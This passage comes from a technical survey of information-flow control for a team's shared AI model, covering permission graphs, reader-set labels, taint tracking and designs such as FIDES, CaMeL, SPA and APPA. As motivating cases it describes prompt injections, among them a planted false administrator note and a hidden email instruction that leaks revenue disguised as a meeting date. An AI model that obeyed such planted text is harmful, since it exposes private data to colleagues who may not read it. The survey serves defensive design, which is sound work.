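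The framework of Siu and colleagues does not cover such an arrangement. They state that it applies to one agent acting for one authenticated user, and that R would have to be extended to specify which agents may act for whom and under what conditions. In a channel, the person asking can change with every message, so the builder has to record who asked for each action. Each delegation also needs its own entry that records who granted it, the agent, the data, the permitted operations and an expiry date.

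*Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, partly specifies a permission graph with a function that takes a user and a piece of information and returns 1 or 0 depending on the current state. Yang and colleagues add levels of authority to settle conflicting requests. They sensibly keep these separate from the rules on disclosure, because a manager whose requests take priority over Ana's doesn't automatically have the right to read her calendar.

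#### Users, agents and resources in Collaborative Memory

A design with separate graphs can still produce a confused deputy. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, let users benefit from notes that agents saved while working for other people. They use two graphs that change over time. One records which agents each user may call, and the other which resources each agent may open. Each saved note m keeps a list of the agents that contributed to it, A(m), and the resources they used, R(m). When agent a works for user u at time t, it may draw on the notes that satisfy

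A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

The condition requires that the user may call every agent that contributed to the note, and that the current agent may open every resource used to produce it. It does not require that the user may open those resources. Ana may call the team's assistant, and the assistant may open the salary record, so a shared note about Ben's raise meets the condition when Ana asks about the budget. The design also has private notes, which only the user they came from can use, but a separate rule has to classify this note as private.

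Rezazadeh and colleagues tested how their system handles changing permissions, using five users and five agents. Each agent had one collection of scientific texts. They increased the number of user–agent links from 5 to 25 and then withdrew some. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources that the graph allowed. This is good evidence that the system follows its graphs. The test can't reveal the gap above, because with one collection per agent, permission to call an agent is in effect permission to read its collection.

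If an assistant holds everyone's data, the builder should add a third graph, from users to resources, and require that user u be allowed to open everything in R(m). For a reply in the channel, every member of the channel would have to meet that condition.

#### Chains of agents

The problem gets worse when agents send requests to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission sending a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepting the request as legitimate. Language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. So if Ana's agent asks a payroll agent for Ben's salary, the request has to include Ana's identity, and the payroll software has to check whether she is allowed to see his salary.

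Developers can't assume that their tools do this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether a call is authorised with the particular values it contains. In a test with LangChain, a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account went through. A separate check against a fixed list of approved accounts stopped the same call.

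### Where the edges come from

The software can derive most edges from existing permissions. If the wiki's settings let Ben read a page, the software can add the access edge (Ben, page) and the flow edge (page, Ben). This is quick, but it also carries over any mistakes in the permissions. A salary file left open to the whole company may have gone unnoticed for years, and an assistant that searches every file will make it much easier to find.

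Group membership supplies edges for several people at once. By default, data may go to a group g only if it may go to each of its members:

(s, g) ∈ F only if (s, m) ∈ F for every member m of g

The next section turns this into a calculation on reader sets, the lists of people who may receive each piece of data. The channel's membership list has to be current when the assistant posts. If newcomers can read older messages, the channel's future members count as readers too. The operator can hide older messages from them or recheck those messages before admitting anyone.

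Other edges come from consent. GAAP starts with an empty list of permissions and adds to it as the assistant works. Each entry combines a named piece of data, an outside party, and "allow" or "deny". If a tool call would disclose something that no entry covers, GAAP pauses and prompts the user for a decision, such as whether to send the contents of a certain file to a certain address. The user can also allow a disclosure once or withdraw a permission later. GAAP treats the company that runs the language model as an outside party too, so the user decides which data the model may receive.

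Users have to answer a lot of questions this way. In a trial with 100 tasks, Stanley and colleagues found that remembering answers cut the number of questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. For one early task, the number fell from 57 to 7. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other twenty, so someone with more varied work would probably avoid fewer questions. GAAP blocked all seven kinds of disclosure attack on twenty tasks. On two other sets of tasks, it took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent.

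GAAP has one user, who owns all the data and answers all the permission questions. In a team, the software would have to ask Ana about her calendar even when Ben made the request, and ask her in private, because the question could reveal an appointment. GAAP also doesn't protect what users type into their prompts. Users are supposed to write "my age" and let the system look up the number, which colleagues chatting in a channel are unlikely to do consistently.

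Delegation passes on permissions that someone already holds. Surapani and colleagues say that authority should only shrink along a chain of delegation. If Ana lets the assistant read her calendar for scheduling, the assistant may let a helper agent read Thursday's entries but not edit them. If she withdraws her permission, the helper must lose access too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them.

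### Who may change an edge

Permission to read data shouldn't include permission to share it. Carla may read Ben's salary record, but she should not be able to add Ana to its readers. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for shared workspaces, where owners have full control, stewards can edit the contents and the task descriptions, and viewers can ask questions but can't change the original.

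Ownership is clear for Ana's calendar but less so for Ben's salary record, which is about Ben but belongs to the company. Ben can tell Ana what he earns, but whether he can have the assistant send her the payroll entry depends on the company's rules. The graph should therefore record who must approve new edges from each source.

The language model should never be able to change the graph. Siu and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious document plants a false note in the assistant's memory that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database. When Alice later asks for data, the assistant treats her as an administrator. The attack fails if separate software decides whether to grant access and reads permissions only from a store that the model can't write to.

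Mellafe Zuvic goes further and argues that no part of the rules may come from a model's output, even if a model drafted them in advance, and that the rules must stay fixed for the whole conversation. Fixed rules suit payments, where the list of approved accounts rarely changes. But a thread in a team channel can go on for weeks, and Ana couldn't withdraw her consent until it ended. It would be better to let people change their own edges at any time through a settings page that requires a login, with each change taking effect from the next message.

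### Judging the whole route

A system that checks each transfer separately can approve one that leads to a leak later. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben each have an agent. Ana's agent may tell a scheduling agent about her medical appointment so that it leaves time for the journey. The scheduling agent then briefs another agent, which writes the invitation that Ben receives. The first transfer is fine, but after it, the reason for Ana's absence could reach Ben in two more transfers.

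In *Judging Before Propagation*, Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) examine the whole route before releasing any information. They draw a graph of the task, with an arrow for each planned transfer of information from one agent to another. These arrows are predictions and grant no permission. For each piece of information, a language model applies contextual integrity to every transfer on the planned route, taking into account what each recipient has already received. The flow is acceptable only if every transfer is acceptable.

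Their system has two modes. Full-Scope withholds the information from the start if any later transfer would be inappropriate, so the scheduling agent would never learn about the appointment. Auto-Region shares the information until the next transfer would be inappropriate, then removes it, so the scheduling agent would know the reason but the agent writing the invitation would not.

Wu and colleagues tested both on 144 cases with four agents each, one or two of which an attacker controlled:

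| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Judging each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Looking ahead prevented most of the leaks that remained under step-by-step judging, with little loss of accuracy. But the loss depends on which model does the judging. With a different judge, accuracy fell from 81.0% without protection to 68.4% under Auto-Region and 62.2% under Full-Scope. Some leaks got through in both modes, so a team should still run the fixed flow check on whatever the judge approves. The method assumes the plan doesn't change during a task, but a chat assistant often decides its next step only after seeing the result of the last one.

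### What a fixed graph cannot express

A user can combine permitted pieces of information to infer a forbidden fact. Suppose the wiki gives the total pay of the three colleagues, and Carla has told the channel what she earns. The assistant may repeat both figures to Ana, because each source and destination pair is in the flow relation. Ana can then subtract Carla's pay and her own from the total to get Ben's.

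*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) handles combinations of actions by checking each request against what the agent has already done in the session. The check takes 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests on an idle machine. But agents under the full system had task success rates 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points lower in the two settings tested. Someone also has to specify the forbidden combinations, and it would be hard to think of every sum that reveals someone's salary.

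A fixed graph, like a list of permitted readers, cannot represent the purpose of a request. A builder could draw a separate graph for each purpose, but would then have to decide which purpose each request serves.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) make that decision again for each request. Their software turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate that lists the operations and data the request justifies. It hides tools the certificate doesn't cover and checks each proposed call against the certificate. If Carla asked about meeting times, the certificate would cover calendars and leave out payroll. A certificate can only narrow the standing permissions, so a mistake in reading the request can't give anyone new rights.

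It can still fail to narrow them enough. In 306 trials with real models, the system never carried out an unsafe action, but it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates of 9% to 27%. A stricter version removed those drafts but completed far fewer legitimate tasks. In a team's assistant, if a certificate were too broad, Carla would occasionally see a salary figure she didn't ask for, but the flow relation would still keep it from Ana.

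## Attaching labels to data and combining them

The flow check works only if the software has a record of which sources a piece of text came from, and this record is usually kept as labels. The software attaches a label to data when it first reads it. When it derives something from several inputs, it computes the new label as the join of the inputs' labels.

### Denning's lattice

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out in 1976 the conditions that labels and joins have to meet. Write A → B if information with label A may flow to a place with label B, and A ⊕ B for the join of A and B. If a program computes a value from inputs a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

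label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b)

Every input must be allowed to flow to the join. Otherwise a program could remove a restriction just by adding zero to a secret number. The join must also be no stricter than necessary, so any place that may receive A and may receive B may also receive A ⊕ B.

A finite set of labels with such an order and join, and with a least restrictive label at the bottom, forms a lattice. The simplest example is the military scale from unclassified to top secret. Data may move only to an equal or stricter label. The Bell–LaPadula model, developed for the US Department of Defense in the 1970s, applies this rule to programs, which may not read data above their clearance or write to files below it. Biba's model of 1977 reverses the rule so that unreliable data cannot affect reliable data.

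Labels can also be sets. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each file has a label that lists the kinds of data the file may contain. Medical data may go into a file labelled "medical and financial", but data derived from both medical and financial data may not go into a file labelled only "medical".

Because of the second property, a lattice cannot forbid a combination if it allows each of the parts. So, like the permission graph, it can't stop Ana from working out Ben's pay by subtraction unless she is denied access to the team's total or Carla's pay.

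### From the permission graph to reader sets

For a shared assistant, the most useful label is a reader set, which the builder can take straight from the flow relation F in the permission graph:

readers(s) = { d : (s, d) ∈ F }

Now take some outgoing data y with sources L(y) and recipients D. The data-isolation rule of Siu and colleagues requires an arrow from every source to every recipient. A single recipient d passes that test exactly when d belongs to readers(s) for every source s, which means that d lies in the intersection of all the reader sets. The whole message therefore passes exactly when

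D ⊆ ⋂ readers(s), taken over every s in L(y)

So the label test and the graph test always give the same answer, and the join of two reader sets is their intersection. For the three colleagues, this gives:

| Sources of the text | Who may receive it | May it go to the team channel? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Ana, Ben and Carla | Yes |
| Wiki and salary record | Ben and Carla | No, because Ana reads the channel |
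| Wiki and Ana's calendar | Ana | No, because Ben and Carla read it |
| Ana's calendar and salary record | Nobody | No |

The last row would apply if Carla asked for a time to discuss Ben's pay on a morning when Ana was away. Carla isn't allowed to see the calendar and Ana isn't allowed to see the salary, so the assistant could write the answer but not give it to anyone.

The table treats the channel as the set of its members. This is enough if any information that all members may read may also be posted in the channel. If an owner would let the assistant tell each colleague something privately but not post it where the chat keeps a history, the reader sets have to list the channel as a separate entry.

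Two details can cause mistakes in an implementation. First, a smaller reader set is a stricter label, so the order of labels is the reverse of set inclusion. When Costa and colleagues write S ⊑ R for sets of readers, they mean that everyone in R is also in S. Second, the intersection of no sets is everyone. If a bug leaves a reply with an empty list of sources, the formula will allow anyone to read it, so the software has to treat a missing label as an error rather than an absence of restrictions.

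*On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* (Denning, Denning and Graham, 1976) proves the more general result that any finite flow policy can become a lattice without adding or losing a permitted flow, if the policy lets data stay where it is and permits every flow that a chain of permitted flows would produce. The theorem applies to the permission graph if "Ana as a reader" and "messages from Ana" are separate nodes. The graph must not infer permissions from chains, but with separate nodes there are none, because no arrow from a source ends where another begins.

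Their construction labels each node with the set of nodes that may flow into it. This suggests a second kind of label for the assistant, which lists a text's sources instead of its readers. Joining two such labels means taking their union, and a message may be sent if all its sources appear on the recipient's list. A source list takes more space than a reader set, but it stays correct when permissions change. If Ana withdraws a colleague's access to her calendar, the software can look up the new readers of everything that came from the calendar, whereas a stored reader set would be out of date.

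*MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, uses some of each. When an agent writes a note based on other notes, the software stores the intersection of their permissions. When an agent later searches the memory, the software checks each note's stored permission and the sources the note refers to directly. It removes forbidden notes before ranking the results, because if it only lowered their scores, one that matched the search closely enough could still rank first.

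### When owners do not trust one another

An empty reader set blocks everyone without recording who could lift the block. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, solved this by keeping each owner's restrictions separate. Their label is a list of policies, each with an owner and the readers that owner accepts. For text based on the calendar and the salary record, it would be

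{ Ana: Ana; company: Ben, Carla }

Only someone whom every owner accepts may read the text, which at the moment is nobody. But each owner may relax its own policy. If Ana agrees to let Carla see this particular answer, the label becomes

{ Ana: Ana, Carla; company: Ben, Carla }

and the assistant may send the answer to Carla. Ana cannot add herself to the company's readers, and the company cannot release anything from her calendar. Nobody has to appoint an administrator whom both of them trust with everything, as earlier systems required.

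*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, a later article by Myers and Liskov, gives an example with the same deadlock. Bob wants to prepare his tax return with a program called WebTax, which uses a secret database owned by a firm called Preparer. The intermediate results depend on both Bob's finances and the database, so neither Bob nor Preparer may read them. WebTax has Preparer's authority, so it can remove Preparer's policy from the finished form and give the form to Bob. It can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't send his finances to anyone else.

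Myers and Liskov recommend giving only a small part of such a program the authority to release data. In an assistant, that part should be ordinary software, for the same reason that the model must not be able to change the permission graph.

Policies can also name groups and roles. A member of the payroll group may act for the group, and so may read whatever the group may read. When somebody joins payroll, the administrator changes one membership record and no labels. The label on an output has to include everyone who can actually read it. In Myers and Liskov's example, several people can walk up to a printer, so the software has to count all of them as readers of anything it prints. It has to count every member of a channel in the same way.

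They check most labels before a program runs, because a check that fails during the run can itself reveal something about the data. An assistant's software can't check a language model's output in advance, because the output doesn't exist until the model writes it. The software has to check it then and accept that people may notice when a message is blocked.

### Labels for who may have written the data

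Reader sets protect confidentiality, while integrity labels record who may have influenced the data. When integrity labels are sets of people, their join is the union of those sets. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, so any of the four could have contributed to a text that combines them. If only Ana can edit her calendar but all three colleagues can edit the wiki, a summary of both has three possible writers. If strangers can send Ana invitations that appear in her calendar, they are possible writers too.

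Privacy depends on integrity because people can loosen restrictions on their data, and the software has to verify that the request came from them. Suppose Ben edits a wiki page to say that Ana has agreed to share her calendar with the team. The assistant reads the page and asks the software to release the calendar. The calendar's reader set is correct, but it doesn't show where the request came from. The request's integrity label shows that Ben may have written part of the text that led to it. If only Ana can release her calendar, the software should refuse.

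Costa and colleagues describe two rules that an operator can use separately or together:

1. The assistant may take an action with real consequences only if everything that influenced it came from trusted sources.
2. The assistant may send data through a channel only if everyone who reads the channel may read the data.

The second rule alone doesn't stop someone from planting instructions in a document, but it limits the damage because the data can reach only people who were allowed to have it. The first rule alone lets data go to people outside its reader set, as long as no untrusted text was involved. Costa and colleagues say one can assume such releases are intentional. That assumption is generous, since they also point out that models misread instructions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. An operator should apply both rules to Ben's salary.

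An integrity label also doesn't guarantee that a text is accurate. Myers and Liskov note that a routine meant to add two numbers might compute something else, so they give code its own integrity label. A language model can make this kind of mistake too. If only Ana's messages went into a summary, we can conclude that nobody else tampered with the input, but the model may still have got her wishes wrong.

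### Tracking labels through an agent loop

Taint tracking computes these labels automatically while the assistant runs. Costa and colleagues give it as a loop, which works as follows in its basic form:

1. A message arrives with a label. The software appends the message to the conversation and joins its label to the conversation's label.
2. The software sends the model the conversation and the list of available tools. It gives the model's output the join of the labels on both.
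3. If the output is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get that label. The software checks the call against the policy and aborts the run if the call fails.
4. The tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels on the call, on the arguments and on all the stored data that the tool may have read. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label.
5. The result becomes the next message, and the loop starts again. If the model writes a final reply instead of a tool call, the loop ends and returns the reply with its label.

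With reader sets, step 4 amounts to

readers(result) = readers(call) ∩ readers(arguments) ∩ readers(stored data the tool may read)

In the original pseudocode, R(f) means the stored data that tool f may read. This R is unrelated to the relation R in the permission graph.

Suppose Ben asks in the channel when the project is due and whether the team can meet before then:

| Event | Readers of the new text | Readers of the conversation afterwards |
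|---|---|---|
| Ben's question arrives | Ana, Ben and Carla | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| The model calls the wiki search | Ana, Ben and Carla | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| The wiki returns the deadline | Ana, Ben and Carla | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| The model calls the calendar tool | Ana, Ben and Carla | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| The calendar returns Ana's entries | Ana | Ana |
| The model writes its reply | Ana | Ana |

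The reply can't go to the channel, even if the model doesn't use the calendar and writes only the deadline. The software can't determine from the label which inputs the model used. The order of the steps therefore matters. The software would have allowed the same sentence if the assistant had posted it before opening the calendar.

A shared assistant needs two changes to the loop. The first is the check on replies, which the builder can add by inspecting every model output before the software acts on it. The second is a different default label for users' messages. Costa and colleagues label these trusted and public by default, which makes sense for a single user. In a shared assistant, Ben's private messages should start with Ben as their only reader and writer.

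Step 4 also needs care when a tool writes to something that other people can see. Denning distinguishes between objects with a fixed label and objects whose label changes with their contents. The assistant's private scratchpad can have a changing label, so if calendar data goes into it, only Ana may then read it. The wiki needs a fixed label because all three colleagues can read it regardless of its label. The software therefore has to check data before writing it to the wiki, and block the calendar data. People need fixed labels too. Denning points out that if a user's clearance rose with the data that user opened, anyone could get top-secret clearance by opening a top-secret file.

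Changing a label can leak information. Suppose the assistant keeps a planning note that Ben can see, and the note disappears from his view whenever Ana's calendar has affected it. Ben then learns something about her calendar each time the note disappears. Denning describes the same problem with files, where removing a file from a user's view could signal a zero to that user. The assistant can avoid this leak by putting anything based on the calendar in a new note and leaving the shared note unchanged.

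Builders must also decide how much text each label covers. Tools often return structured data, and Costa and colleagues let each field have its own label. This works for splitting Ana's calendar into busy hours and everything else, as long as only the busy hours enter the conversation. Free text has no natural divisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that token boundaries don't show which passages should share a label, and suggests using message boundaries or, for web pages, the site each text came from.

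### How fast labels grow

The weakness of this method is label creep, in which restrictions accumulate as labels combine until almost nothing may be sent to anyone. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption for now is that a model's output carries every restriction on its input, which eventually makes the labels useless.

The audience for an answer can shrink quickly as it draws on more documents. Suppose a colleague may read each document with probability one half, independently of the others. An answer built on five documents may go to that colleague only if they may read all five, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For a channel with two such colleagues, whose permissions are independent of each other, the probability is about 0.1%.

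Most companies are more open than that, but an assistant may also have far more than five documents in its context. The table shows how likely it is that one colleague may receive the answer:

| Chance that the colleague may read any one document | 1 document | 5 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The columns count every document in the context, including those the answer doesn't need. If a search returns twenty documents and the model uses only five, the last column still applies, unless the software keeps restricted documents out of the context or works out which documents the answer depends on.

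Real permissions are correlated because people on the same team can usually open the same folders, and this makes the problem less severe. If anyone who could open one of the five documents could open them all, the colleague in the first row could receive the answer half the time instead of 3% of the time. Label creep is therefore worst for questions that draw on documents from several teams, which are also the questions where an assistant with wide access is most useful.

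### Running labels and unlabelled tools in APPA

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that checks an agent's tool calls with labels and, when it blocks a call, looks for an authorised way to go ahead. Each label consists of a reader set and a level of trust. The paper proves a result it calls "Collapse", which sounds like label creep but is something else. After any number of inputs, the label of the whole conversation is

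( R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ , the lowest trust level so far )

Here R₀ is the reader set at the start and R₁ to Rₙ are the reader sets of the inputs. However long a thread goes on, the software has to store only one reader set and one trust level to check the next message. The order of the inputs makes no difference to the final label, and neither does reading the same file twice. (APPA treats stricter labels as lower and not higher, so it calls this operation a meet and not a join. The calculation is the same.)

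The label can only stay the same or get stricter, so once the software has blocked a message because of its label, the assistant cannot unblock it by searching for more information. The assistant needs someone's approval, or an approved program that removes the restricted part. The label can also get stricter only a limited number of times, which is four with three colleagues and two levels of trust.

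Kravchenko and colleagues also found a gap in systems that check only the label a conversation has before a tool runs. Some tools read data and send it in a single call. For example, a tool might post a named person's calendar in the channel. A request for Ana's calendar contains only her name, which everybody may see, so it passes the check. The conversation receives the calendar's label only after the entries have been posted. APPA therefore requires each tool to declare in advance what it will read, and adds that data's label before checking the call. It also checks the actual result before letting the model see it, in case the declaration was wrong.

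Many tools come with no label. APPA marks their results as unknown and lets the agent keep working with them, because treating them as public would leak data and treating them as secret could let one tool halt a whole conversation. When the agent tries to send something that depends on an unknown source, the software runs a registered function to determine the missing label. The operator sets a limit in advance on how permissive the function's answer may be. For a new expenses tool, the limit might allow only Ben and Carla, so a wrong answer could never open the results to Ana. If no function is registered, or if the function fails, the software blocks the message.

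This lets a team start using labels before it has labelled every tool. But the limit only restricts how much damage a wrong classification can do. If the function labels something meant for Carla alone as readable by Ben and Carla, Ben will be able to receive it.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office scenarios. In one, the agent had to combine a personnel file with a finance file, and only the chief financial officer was allowed to receive the result, although the user also asked for a copy to go to the controller. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the system completed 176 of 200 runs, or 88%, and no attack succeeded. Completion fell to 35% without the suggestions for getting past a block, and to 56.5% without separate side conversations for reading restricted data. Removing either feature still let no attacks through. Strict labels were enough to keep the data in, but the system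 needed authorised ways round them to complete most runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to exercise these features, so an ordinary office would probably run into fewer blocks.

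## Keeping restricted data out of the model's context

Once restricted text enters a conversation, it limits where everything written afterwards may be sent. A builder can avoid much of this by controlling what the model reads. The simplest designs withhold restricted data entirely, so the assistant can't do any task that needs it. More complex designs let the assistant move the data around, or have a second model read it, while the model that plans the work sees only a name for it.

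### A separate context for each audience

The most basic protection is a separate context for every user. When Ben writes to the assistant in private, the software assembles the context from his conversation and the data he is allowed to read. Nothing Ben types can make the model repeat Ana's messages, because the model never received them. Its choice of action can't depend on them either, so this design stops implicit flows as well as explicit ones. Data can still leak through shared caches, shared memory and tools with broad permissions, which need their own protection.

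The software should keep one context per audience and treat a channel as its own audience, because everyone in the channel reads the replies. With one context per person, the assistant could answer Ben's question in the channel using his private context and post his salary.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts one sub-agent per customer, each with access only to that customer's data. This suits a help desk, where answering one customer rarely requires another's records. It works much less well for a team, because the agent needs Ana's calendar to answer the meeting question, but the context it answers from must not contain that calendar.

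### Retrieval that checks every participant

Many assistants search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the context. Checking the permissions of the person who asked isn't enough if other people will read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, therefore require that everyone involved may read a document before the model receives it. If D is the set of participants, document s may enter the context only if

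D ⊆ readers(s)

Every participant may read every document that passes, so the intersection of the documents' reader sets includes all the participants. The software can then send the reply without working out which documents the model used.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an email attack. Bob emails Alice to ask her to suggest a day for a meeting. He also hides an instruction in the email for her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. A filter that looks for financial figures would probably miss the leak too. Under the participant rule, the model never receives the revenue figure, because Bob isn't allowed to read it.

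When a useful document fails the test, the assistant asks Alice for consent or, if running unsupervised, leaves the document out. Asking about the document is a better safeguard than asking Alice to review the draft, because the date in the draft looks harmless, but she might well wonder why a reply about a meeting needs revenue figures.

The software should apply the access rule before it ranks the search results. If it took the ten best matches and then removed the forbidden ones, Ben's search would return fewer passages whenever Ana's private notes were among those ten, and he could infer from a sparse answer that such notes exist.

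The same rule applies to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a company's own documents. A fine-tuned model may reveal what it learned, so Bhatt and colleagues allow people to use it only if they may read every document in the training data. The whole team could use a model trained on the project wiki, but only Ben and Carla could use one trained on both the wiki and Ben's salary record. Adding documents therefore tends to reduce the number of people who can use the model. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning includes a method that looks for a large group of people who may all read every document in a large set.

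Participant-aware retrieval is probably the best default for questions about company documents. But it can leave an answer incomplete without anyone noticing, whereas a label check would have blocked the answer. The assistant could state in every channel reply that it searched only what all the members can read. If it added the notice only when it had left something out, the notice would reveal that restricted material exists.

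### Passing data by reference

Some tasks require the assistant to move data that the model doesn't need to read. Suppose Ana asks in the channel for her Thursday appointments in a private message. The model has to call the calendar tool and then the message tool, but it can do both without seeing the appointments. FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, makes this possible by storing the result of a tool call in a variable. With reader sets as labels, it would work like this:

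1. Ana's request arrives in the channel. The conversation's readers are Ana, Ben and Carla. The model calls the calendar tool.
2. The tool returns the appointments, which only Ana may read. Showing them to the model would shrink the conversation's readers to Ana alone. The software therefore stores them, together with their label, under a new name such as "calendar-1".
3. The software adds only the name to the conversation, whose label stays the same.
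4. The model calls the message tool, with Ana as the recipient and "calendar-1" as the text.
5. The software replaces the name with the stored appointments and checks their label against the recipient. Ana may read them, so the message goes out.

If the model had addressed the message to the channel, the check in step 5 would have blocked it. The conversation remains open to all three colleagues, so the assistant can still post the project deadline. Under the basic tracking loop, it could not have done so after opening the calendar.

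FIDES hides a result only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter, so a passage from the wiki goes straight to the model. FIDES can also apply this test to each part of a structured result. If Ana has released her busy hours to the channel, the model receives the hours while the titles stay hidden.

The structure of a result can reveal information even when its contents are hidden. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages, and the planner finds that channel by counting the hidden messages in each one without reading them. The count is harmless there, but if the software hid Ana's appointments one by one inside a visible list, the model could tell Ben how many she has. To prevent this, the builder should label the whole list as private so that the software hides it under a single name.

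### A second model that reads the hidden data

If Ana wants a summary of her appointments rather than a copy, some model has to read them. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One, the planner, sees the user's request and the names of the variables, and can call tools. The other, a quarantined model, reads the contents of the variables but cannot call tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a new variable, and the planner sees only that variable's name.

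For Ana's summary, the planner would fetch the calendar, have the quarantined model summarise "calendar-1", and send her the result, "summary-1". The summary inherits the calendar's label, so a paraphrase is as restricted as the original. Someone who hid instructions in a calendar invitation could spoil the summary, but those instructions would never reach the model that can call tools.

The quarantined model should receive only the variables it needs and start each query with an empty context. If it read the calendar and the salary record in one query, nobody could receive the result.

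Zhou and colleagues show that the model reading restricted data can still use some tools. In their system, ELBA, agents write Haskell programs, and a sub-agent can read restricted data in isolation. The sub-agent's label gets stricter as it reads, and the software checks its later tool calls against that label. For example, a sub-agent that had read Ana's calendar could message Ana but could not post in the channel. The sub-agent returns a sealed result, which leaves the main agent's label unchanged.

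### Why some requests still fail

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, ending in a reply, completes it whatever the stored data happens to be. Write solutions(t, d) for the sequences that complete task t when the data is d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ solutions(t, d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Sending Ana a summary is data-independent, because the planner takes the same three steps whether her day is empty or full. Booking a room only if Ana is free is data-dependent, because the planner needs some information about the calendar to choose the next step.

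FIDES lets the planner inspect a variable in such cases, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. After inspecting the calendar, the planner can't write to the channel again in that conversation. It can still open the poll from the earlier example, which takes no text input, because explicit secrecy allows the choice of action to reveal something about restricted data.

The meeting question is also data-dependent, but better planning wouldn't rescue it, because the answer itself needs Ana's permission.

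### Checking the flows in a plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) has the planner write a complete program before any outside data arrives, so an instruction planted in that data can change a value but can't add a step to the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the planner works from the user's request, a quarantined model processes untrusted text, and a special interpreter runs the program. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and it checks these records before every tool call.

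Bhatt and colleagues object that their 7 May attack would still succeed, because a fixed program can look up the revenue and draft the reply as Bob intended. They add that hidden encodings can defeat CaMeL's policies. That is a fair criticism of a policy that checks wording, or of one that lets Alice approve the draft. It seems less convincing against a policy based on who may read the data, because the proposed date would inherit the revenue figure's label however the model encoded it. CaMeL would then block the email, if someone had written the right policy for the email tool.

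CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's exceptions and flexible data types make it hard to analyse the flows in a program before running it. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) avoid this difficulty with a much smaller language. Its six kinds of step retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch, or loop. It has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so the software can determine from the plan which values each step depends on. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) had already checked whole plans made from the user's request alone.

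SPA goes through the plan before any tool runs and computes a label for each step:

label(step) = label(control) ⊕ label(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values the step uses. The control label combines the label of the request with the labels of all the conditions and loops that determine whether the step runs. If any tool call breaks the policy, SPA rejects the whole plan.

Suppose a plan opens a poll if Ana's Tuesday is full and otherwise confirms the usual slot. Which action runs depends on her calendar, so SPA labels both as readable only by Ana. SPA refuses the plan because Ben would see either action. It checks both branches, so it also catches leaks through a step that doesn't run. The refusal reveals nothing about Ana's Tuesday because SPA hasn't opened her calendar yet.

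SPA handles forbidden text in a reply more leniently. It replaces the text with a redaction marker and delivers the rest. This could leak information in a shared assistant. If only one branch of a condition displays anything, the marker appears only when that branch runs, so Ben can tell which branch ran. A builder should reject such plans outright.

SPA also sets one confidentiality limit per tool, so a general message tool would have the same limit for every recipient. A shared assistant would need a separate tool, or at least a separate policy entry, for each destination.

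The table compares the designs on four requests in the team channel, supposing that the builder has set up FIDES and SPA with reader sets and checks on replies:

| Request | Separate contexts or participant-aware retrieval | FIDES | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for the project deadline | Works | Works | Works |
| Ana asks for a private summary of her Thursday | Works only if she asks in private | Works | Works if messages to Ana have their own policy |
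| Ben asks the assistant to confirm the usual slot or open a poll, depending on Ana's calendar | Fails | Works, but shows whether Ana is free | Fails |
| Ben asks whether Ana is free on Tuesday | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Yes-or-no answers and what they leak

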